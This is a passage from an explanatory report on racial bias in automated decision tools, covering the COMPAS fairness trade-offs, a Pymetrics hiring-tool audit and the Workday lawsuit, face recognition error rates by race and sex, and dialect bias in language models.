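- Among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have a new arrest.
- People without a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
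- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every case perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without a new arrest, and y the average score of those with one. The group's average score is then (1 − p)x + py. Under the first condition this must equal p, since scores that match the actual rates average out to the base rate. Solving for p gives p = x/(1 + x − y). The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1, because the formula becomes 0/0 and no longer determines p.

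Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups come close to one of these two cases. The conflict remains if a human judge replaces the software, because the proof applies however the scores are produced.

The theorems do not settle whether COMPAS is fair. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge comparing two defendants with the same score needs that score to mean the same thing for both. The theorems also do not rule out other sources of bias. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. Part of the remaining gap could come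 from COMPAS inputs missing from the Broward data, such as criminal associates.

### Policing and the base rate

All these calculations count a new arrest as a new crime. Suppose that 60% of the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that police arrest five out of six of the offenders in one group and two out of three in the other. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 40%, the same as in the example above. A score could predict those arrests accurately and still rate one group as higher risk, even though both reoffend at the same rate. COMPAS also uses previous arrests as an input, so uneven policing can affect both the score and the outcome used to check it.

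Such distortion could be large. FBI figures for 2015, which Chouldechova cites, show that police solved 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of reported property crimes. Many people with no recorded reoffence may therefore have committed crimes that police never traced to them. These figures do not show a racial difference. Showing one would require comparing how often police arrest Black and white people who have committed the same offence.

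Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) say in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that there is ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police look for on their own initiative. This matters for the general recidivism score, which covers misdemeanours as well as serious crimes. In the Broward data, even driving with an expired licence could count as a new offence.

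Some criminologists regard arrests for violent crime as a nearly unbiased measure of who commits it. Victims report many of these crimes, police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest, and the racial mix of the offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people arrested. Fogliato and colleagues tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

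If this pattern holds for people released by the courts, re-arrest data would understate violent reoffending by Black people relative to white people, the opposite of the distortion expected for drug offences. Fogliato and colleagues attribute most of the difference to lower arrest rates in places where more offenders are Black. They suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents with long experience of discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate. When they adjusted for the details of each crime, the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. Their data also exclude unreported crimes.

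*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates the bias against Black defendants in the Broward data at 12% to 19%, depending on which of three methods is used. All three are meant to separate the effect of race from that of the other recorded variables. But those variables may also reflect past policing, so the estimate does not measure the gap between arrests and crimes committed.

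In the hospital case, researchers could replace cost with a measure of illness and see how much the bias shrank. Nobody can run the same test here, because court records don't include undetected crimes. Unequal base rates are mathematically certain to affect COMPAS's errors, but researchers can only infer that policing contributes to the unequal base rates, and they don't know by how much.

### COMPAS and newer tools

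COMPAS remains in use. In the draft report *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) describes it as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, with users in hundreds of jurisdictions. The jail, in New Mexico, uses it within 72 hours of admission to help decide how closely to guard each person. Severson tested how well the resulting security levels predicted misconduct in the jail, using 40,170 stays between 2021 and 2024. Severson compared results by age and sex but not by race, and the tool's exact weights are still secret.

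Recent academic work on race and COMPAS mostly re-examines Broward County. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compares how soon Black and white defendants with the same risk level were rearrested, to detect influences beyond the score. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examines whether the score mainly identifies people who are under 25 or Black rather than people who will reoffend. Both use ProPublica's data on people assessed in 2013 and 2014, which cannot show how COMPAS performs elsewhere today.

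The federal prison system uses a newer tool called PATTERN, which it introduced under the First Step Act. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment*, tested its predictive strength and its racial and ethnic neutrality. According to a Crime in America blog post, *Risk Assessment Still Has Issues Regarding Race Disparities*, a government-sponsored review has examined the tool over several years and has repeatedly found problems with racial neutrality. The review measures recidivism by new arrests and imprisonment, so its results depend partly on whom the police arrest.

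## A hiring tool used by 150 employers

About 150 employers used a hiring tool made by Pymetrics. Findings about racial gaps in its results depend on whether the jobs are analysed together or separately. Researchers at Pymetrics analysed them together and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed each job separately and found such a gap for Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs they could test.

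The researchers, from Stanford and two other American universities, obtained Pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 3,372,132 people who sent 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them large companies in finance, manufacturing and technology. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information, but it could not edit or veto the research.

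### How the tool scored applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. The models used only data on how people played. They had no access to names or dialect, the details that researchers vary when they audit chatbots for racial bias.

Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from a random selection of profiles in the Pymetrics database. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes these employees as top performers. The label was therefore whether someone already worked for the client in that role, a proxy for being good at the job. Each model gave applicants a score between 0 and 1, and the tool recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2% of the applicants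 for a position.

Employers made the final decisions, and Bommasani and colleagues had no record of whom the employers interviewed or hired. The researchers count applicants the tool did not recommend as rejected, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read.

To prevent bias, Pymetrics aimed to design games whose scores did not correlate with race or sex, and it published its software for testing models. Outside researchers funded by Pymetrics inspected seven models and found that the training method constrained the models to avoid large gaps between groups. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents that audit as an example of accountable AI done well.

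### The four-fifths rule, one job at a time

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates. Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 white applicants for a job (60%) and 40 of 100 Black applicants (40%). The impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

A low ratio can also arise by chance, so the researchers required a statistically significant difference as well. They divided the gap between the two rates by its standard error:

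z = (0.60 − 0.40) / √[p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/100)]

Here p is the rate for both groups together, 160/300 or 0.53, and z is 3.3. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. With a tenth as many applicants and the same two rates, z would be 1.0, and the job would pass despite its ratio of 0.67.

A test run on hundreds of positions will still flag some by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction that made the test stricter. They tested a racial group's results only for positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The table gives the results for the two groups most affected.

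| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions below the threshold | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Only four positions fell below the threshold for white applicants and six for Hispanic applicants. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number for Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

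If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions as often as the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, rounds this to 40,000. Of the applicants, 31% of Black and 19% of Asian people applied to flagged positions. The summary gives 26% and 15%, which are the percentages of their applications that went to those positions.

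About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect they have undercounted both the flagged positions and the people who applied to them. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who withheld their race got different results from those who stated it.

### Why the pooled figures looked acceptable

Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, above 0.8.

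Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

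The pooled figures pass the test even though the figures for the finance job fail it badly. The warehouse's preference for other Black applicants does not help a Black applicant who was turned down for the finance job.

Reversals this large were rare in the real data because so few positions fell below the threshold for white applicants. Dilution probably mattered more, since only about a quarter of Black applications went to the flagged positions. At those positions, the Black recommendation rate averaged 29 percentage points below that of the top group (11,513 divided by 39,986). Spread over all Black applications, the shortfall is 7.5 points. The gap between Black and white applicants would have to reach 11.7 points before the pooled ratio dropped below 0.8.

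The federal guidelines apply the rule to each job because they are meant to detect discrimination by a single employer. A vendor that serves 156 employers can pass a pooled test even if some of those employers would fail if tested separately. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, does not clearly prevent this. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

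### Turned down everywhere

When employers share a vendor, the same person can also fail one employer's screening after another. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so someone who applied for several jobs within a year usually had only one set of results. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, though very few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

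Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the overall average, and each decision had been independent, the figure would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people than expected were rejected for every position they applied for. This was true for every number of applications they examined. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is only about 20 people.

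Bommasani and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers conclude that the excess may be specific to centralised screening. But the economists designed their applications to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate may do badly everywhere even if each employer judges independently. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality.

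The researchers also had Pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people apply only for some kinds of jobs in some places. When the researchers limited each person to models that had scored people with overlapping applications, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

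### Possible causes of the racial gap

Bommasani and colleagues measured the disparity but did not isolate its source. They did not retrain any models or see how Pymetrics had developed them, so the explanations are conjectures.

The training examples are an obvious possible source of racial bias. Suppose 5% of the employees and 15% of the database profiles are Black, and the two sets are the same size. Then 75% of the Black people in the training data are non-employees, compared with 47% of everyone else. Any style of play that is more common among Black players will help the model predict who is not an employee, even if it has nothing to do with the job. Pymetrics constrained the training to prevent this, but a model that treats groups evenly on the data used to build it may not do so on later applicants.

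Country may be a confounder. The tool screened applicants worldwide, of whom 16% gave the United States as their country, 7% gave India, and more than half gave none. If Asian and white applicants for the same job tended to come from different countries, part of the gap between them could reflect differences in schooling or familiarity with such games. The study's implications for American law are also limited, because the researchers applied a US test to many people outside the United States.

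Some of the gap could also come from differences in traits that matter for the work. The study had no data on job performance, so it cannot show whether the games predict it. The cutoff at 0.5 could have widened any original difference in scores, as it did for the lender with two districts.

An experiment like the one on the hospital score could tell some of these explanations apart. Pymetrics could retrain its models with different employees or different comparison profiles, then score the same applicants again and check whether the gap shrinks. The simulation with 495 models showed that rescoring people is practical.

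### Intended discrimination and disparate impact

A claim of disparate treatment under Title VII requires evidence of intent, which is hard to find when a developer has left race out of the model, but a claim of disparate impact does not. An impact ratio below 0.8 can justify an investigation or support a lawsuit, but it does not make a tool illegal by itself. The employer can answer that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether Pymetrics had such an alternative.

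People can disagree about what counts as an adequate alternative. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from a civil rights advocacy group, describes an independent monitor's review of Upstart, which uses AI to make lending decisions. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at lower rates, although it used no proxies for race, and identified changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart rejected the changes because they would make the model less accurate. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy too small to matter in practice.

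In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in September 2025 the EEOC instructed its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. An Amazon delivery driver whose case the agency had closed sued to reopen it. A federal court dismissed the suit in November 2025, ruling that she had no standing to challenge the agency's choice of cases, and suggested that she sue Amazon directly. The order did not change Title VII, so disparate impact is still unlawful, but applicants now have to rely mainly on private lawsuits and state law.

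The order affected little federal litigation over AI hiring tools. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI. It had, however, filed a brief supporting the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading private case.

### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a different vendor from Pymetrics. Every employer rejected him, once within an hour. The plaintiffs argue that his CV could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which would make the training data a possible source of bias, as with Pymetrics. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate,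 Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday disputes this. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes a company statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications".

Mobley sued in 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She also accepted that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent. As the law firm Akin Gump explains, it was plausible that Workday's customers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

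The plaintiffs have had trouble getting data that would show whether the tools produce a racial gap. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records, and refused to order the company to hand them over. Bommasani and colleagues had such records only because a vendor chose to share them, and they worry that their findings may discourage others from sharing theirs.

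In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of large classes of applicants, including Black applicants. Workday opposed the request on November 10. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each customer turns on and configures the tools itself, and that employers' own staff decide whom to reject. It says a court could therefore judge Workday's role only job by job. Counting results job by job exposed the disparity in the Pymetrics data, but judging Workday's role that way could make it harder for applicants to sue together.

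Workday also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined a related age discrimination claim, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. When Judge Lin provisionally approved that group in May 2025, she rejected the argument that the tools' effects might vary between employers, as Law and the Workplace (2025) reported. But courts apply a lenient test at that stage and examine the evidence more closely later. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

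## Face recognition errors by race and skin tone

Government laboratories regularly test face recognition software, and their published results show that most of it mistakes one person for another more often in some racial groups than in others. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the program that British police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database produced a false match, against 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The test photographs were generally good, and the database held about equal numbers from each group, so photo quality and group size cannot explain much of the gap. Government tests provide only indirect evidence for the common explanation that such gaps come from the faces developers use to train the software.

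### How the software compares faces

A face recognition program finds and aligns the face in a photograph, then passes it through a neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers. The network turns the image into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train it on photographs labelled by identity, so that photographs of the same person give similar templates. The trained network can then produce templates for people who were not in its training data, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). NIST tests algorithms from developers around the world.

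The program then calculates how similar two templates are. Real templates are long, but suppose they had only three numbers. Two photographs of one woman might give (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and a photograph of another woman might give (0.2, 0.7, 0.6). The distance between the first two is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) = 0.14. The distance between the first and the third is √(0.7² + 0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.94. A short distance means a high similarity score, and the program reports a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. With a higher threshold, the program reports fewer false matches but misses more genuine ones.

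In a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, the program compares a new photograph with one stored template. In a database search, it looks for a match among everyone enrolled, so there are more chances for error. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of a false match, and the program makes N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

When a search checks someone who is not in the database, the chance of a false match is roughly N × f if that product is small, where N is the number of people in the database and f is the false match rate per comparison. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, about one innocent visitor in 2,000 is falsely matched, or about five a day if 10,000 innocent people visit.

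Police have often searched without a similarity threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, however low their scores. If the person in the search photograph is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever that person's race, and a human reviewer has to reject every one.

### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 study

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, started much of the public debate about race and face software. It tested gender classifiers, which guess from a single photograph whether a face is male or female. Grother and colleagues say it found poor accuracy on Black women, but object that people widely cite it as evidence about face recognition. A gender classifier chooses between two fixed categories, while a recognition program compares two templates, so software could in principle get a woman's sex wrong in every photograph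 and still match her photographs to one another.

Grother and colleagues measured errors in recognition itself by running 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshot records included race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. They did not measure skin tone, so their results concern race and national origin and are not direct evidence about colour.

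False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the high-quality application photographs, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false positives, and people born in Eastern Europe the fewest. On mugshots, American Indians had the most, and African American and Asian people also had high rates. Women generally had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

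Several algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. The researchers detected no false positive gap in some search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia.

### What NIST finds now

Some newer algorithms still have large gaps between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches with 858,098 visa-style photographs in a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs. NIST divides the people pictured into eight groups by sex and region of birth. For each algorithm, it sets the match threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database produce a false match, then uses that threshold for everyone.

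One algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women.

These ratios depend partly on how many women from each region are in the database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each rate by the size of the group reduces the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60. The same adjustment widens the gap for West African women, whose false match rate NIST then puts at about 60 times that of East European women for one algorithm and four times for another.

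Age and sex can widen the gap further. Grother's 2026 talk gives one-to-one results for an algorithm the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. When the algorithm compared people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, it falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

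### The British police database

The British test examined Cognitec's program FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which searches the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test. The National Physical Laboratory mixed photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) into a set of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

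With no threshold, the top result was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs were not in the database, so any match was false. The table shows how often these searches produced a match at each of five thresholds. The last row gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

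| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct matches, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

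At 0.80, the 5.5% rate for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. The difference between Black and white people is statistically clear, but the 0.04% rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, so the exact ratio between the two groups is imprecise.

A false match mainly affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, because police may treat them as a suspect. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the search photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested between 2020 and 2022. Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, although they were about 1% of the arrests in the six groups. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests. The real database is not evenly balanced, so the actual shares will differ.

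The false matches also depend on whom police search for. When the search photographs came equally from all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. The laboratory notes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025 and was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier.

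The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Whether bias is statistically significant depends on the threshold and the number of people in the test as well as on the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.85, the differences in the old algorithm's false positive rates were also not statistically significant.

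### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police later used software from DataWorks Plus to search a database of driving licence photographs for a match to a still from the shop's security video. The search wrongly returned Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, and the software played no further part in the case. The match report carried a warning in bold capitals that it was an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

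Police did little with the result for about four months. In July 2019 they showed a six-photo line-up that included Williams's licence photograph to a security consultant who had seen the theft only on video. The consultant picked Williams. The ACLU, which represented Williams, alleges in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the consultant already knew about the face recognition lead and looked at a still from the video during the line-up. It also alleges that the detective left these facts out of his request for an arrest warrant. Williams's lawyer told NPR in WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020) that police never asked Williams where he had been on the day of the theft.

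The line-up was poor confirmation of the match because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a person working from the same video was likely to see it too.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. The prosecutor later said Williams could have the case removed from his record. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) counts at least three publicly known wrongful arrests in Detroit that involved face recognition. One was of Porcha Woodruff, a heavily pregnant Black woman whom police accused of taking part in a carjacking, although the real culprit had not been visibly pregnant.

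Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. The settlement, described in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, bars police from arresting anyone solely because of a face recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. It also requires independent evidence against a suspect before police hold such a line-up. The city agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

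One wrong match does not show that the software performed worse on Black faces. Michigan Public's *Farmington Hills man sues Detroit police after being wrongly IDed* (2021) reported that the video was grainy and poorly lit and that the licence photograph was out of date. If the state police searched without a minimum similarity score, the software would have returned a possible match for a face of any race.

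Human review can also add racial bias. Grother notes that people are worse than software at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at faces from a group they are not used to.

### Thresholds, lighting and training data

Operators nearly always use one similarity threshold for everyone. If the network gives pairs of strangers from one group higher scores than pairs from another, more of the first group's pairs will pass the threshold and be falsely matched. The difference in scores comes from the network, but the threshold determines how many false matches result.

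The British test measured this directly by changing the threshold while keeping the algorithm and photographs the same. At a threshold of 0.80, the program found about 99% of the volunteers in the database from each group, but false matches were more common for some racial groups than others. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches, but the program then found only 87% of the Black volunteers, compared with 91% of the white and 98% of the Asian volunteers.

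Another option would be a separate threshold for each group, but a system usually can't adjust its threshold according to who is in the photograph. NIST instead suggests a single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false positives.

Lighting mainly explains missed matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists two common faults, underexposure of dark skin and overexposure of fair skin, either of which can make two photographs of the same person look less alike. In the 2019 study, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches on mugshots, which police take with standard lighting and poses. On border photographs, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. This suggests that photography matters, although the time between photographs also affects missed matches and may have differed between groups.

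Poor lighting cannot be the main cause of the gap in false positives, because it also appears in high-quality portraits. But bad images can make false matches more common. Grother shows that very low-resolution faces can get high similarity scores when compared with strangers' faces, which is a risk when police search with a still from a security camera.

The best evidence that training data contributes to the gaps is that some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Developers in China probably train on more East Asian faces, and Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a rough proxy for the people in its training data. But those developers may also design and tune their networks differently. The researchers did not retrain any algorithm or try to establish what caused the gaps, so the role of training data is only inferred.

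Equal numbers of faces in the training data may not be enough to close the gap. NIST says false positive differences arise because developers do not train on diverse data and do not train algorithms to equalise false positive rates between groups. Balancing the data addresses only the first problem, so training could still reduce the overall error while leaving one group's faces harder to tell apart. A general shortage of Black faces also does not easily explain the British results, in which the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. A shortage of Black women in particular could, but the laboratory did not examine the training data.

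Developers can also reduce the gap after training. Some search algorithms adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search. For example, if a woman's photograph gets fairly high scores against thousands of strangers, the program can lower all her scores before it applies the threshold, and a genuine match will still score noticeably higher than the rest. Such methods may explain why some search algorithms show little or no gap, though NIST does not say in its summary which method each developer used.

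### When small error rates matter

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that error rates can differ between groups by a large ratio and still be very small. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men but was still 0.1%, and the rate for Black men was 0.025%. The association adds that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, including early prototypes, and that companies are less likely to sell the weaker ones.

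This is a good reply for many one-to-one checks. When a pharmacist uses face recognition to confirm who is collecting a prescription, almost everyone is who they claim to be, so there are few opportunities for a false match. In a database search, the same rates can produce many errors. The table shows results for a watchlist of 500 people, calculated from the association's figures with the formula for repeated comparisons. The calculation assumes that everyone on the list belongs to the same group as the person searched for.

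| | False match in one comparison | False match in a search of 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.01% | 5% |
| Black men | 0.025% | 12% |
| Black women | 0.1% | 39% |

An operator would normally choose a stricter threshold for such a search, which would lower all three rates. But even a very low rate can produce many false matches in a large database. In NIST's example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A thousand searches for women who are not in the database would produce about 200 false matches, compared with about eight for men, even though the database contains fewer women. This calculation does not apply to algorithms that adjust their scores or avoid comparing every pair, so NIST advises testing searches separately.

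The best algorithms may well have negligible gaps between groups, but buyers do not always choose them, as the British police database shows. People scanned without asking to be are the most exposed to errors, because almost none of them are on the watchlist and any match is therefore likely to be false. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran such a system in its shops. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

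## Language models that judge dialects, accents and names

The way a message is written may indicate the writer's race to a language model, even if the message doesn't state it. Researchers gave models the same messages in African American English and in standard American English. The models associated the African American English versions with worse character traits, less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal verdicts. Some of these models produced only praise when asked directly about African Americans. Later studies found related patterns for accents and names. The size of the bias, and occasionally its direction, depends on whether a model assesses people one at a time or chooses between them.

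### One message in two dialects

A matched audit keeps the content fixed and changes only the dialect, accent or name. Linguists began testing people this way in the 1960s with the matched guise method, in which volunteers heard the same words in different accents and rated the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, Nature, 2024) adapted the method to language models.

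The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, neither version mentions race. The tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". Its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "because they feel too real".

The researchers placed each version in a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each next word. If "lazy" is generally more probable after the African American versions, the model associates the dialect with laziness. They varied the wording of the sentence because small changes can affect a model's predictions. They also repeated the test with tweets that were not translations of each other, since real applicants seldom write the same thing, and found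 broadly consistent results.

The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from surveys between 1933 and 2012 in which Americans chose the words that best described ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English. They were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. People's answers became more favourable over the decades, but the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the answers in any survey.

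### Jobs and criminal verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then measured how strongly the models associated each dialect with 84 occupations. The models associated speakers of African American English less strongly with occupations overall, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. They associated them most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and with jobs in entertainment. Jobs more strongly associated with African American English tended to be less prestigious, although the strength of the association explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

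The researchers asked the models to judge an imaginary criminal trial in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The gap in convictions appeared in every model tested. The gap in death sentences appeared in all but T5, where one of the smaller versions was the exception.

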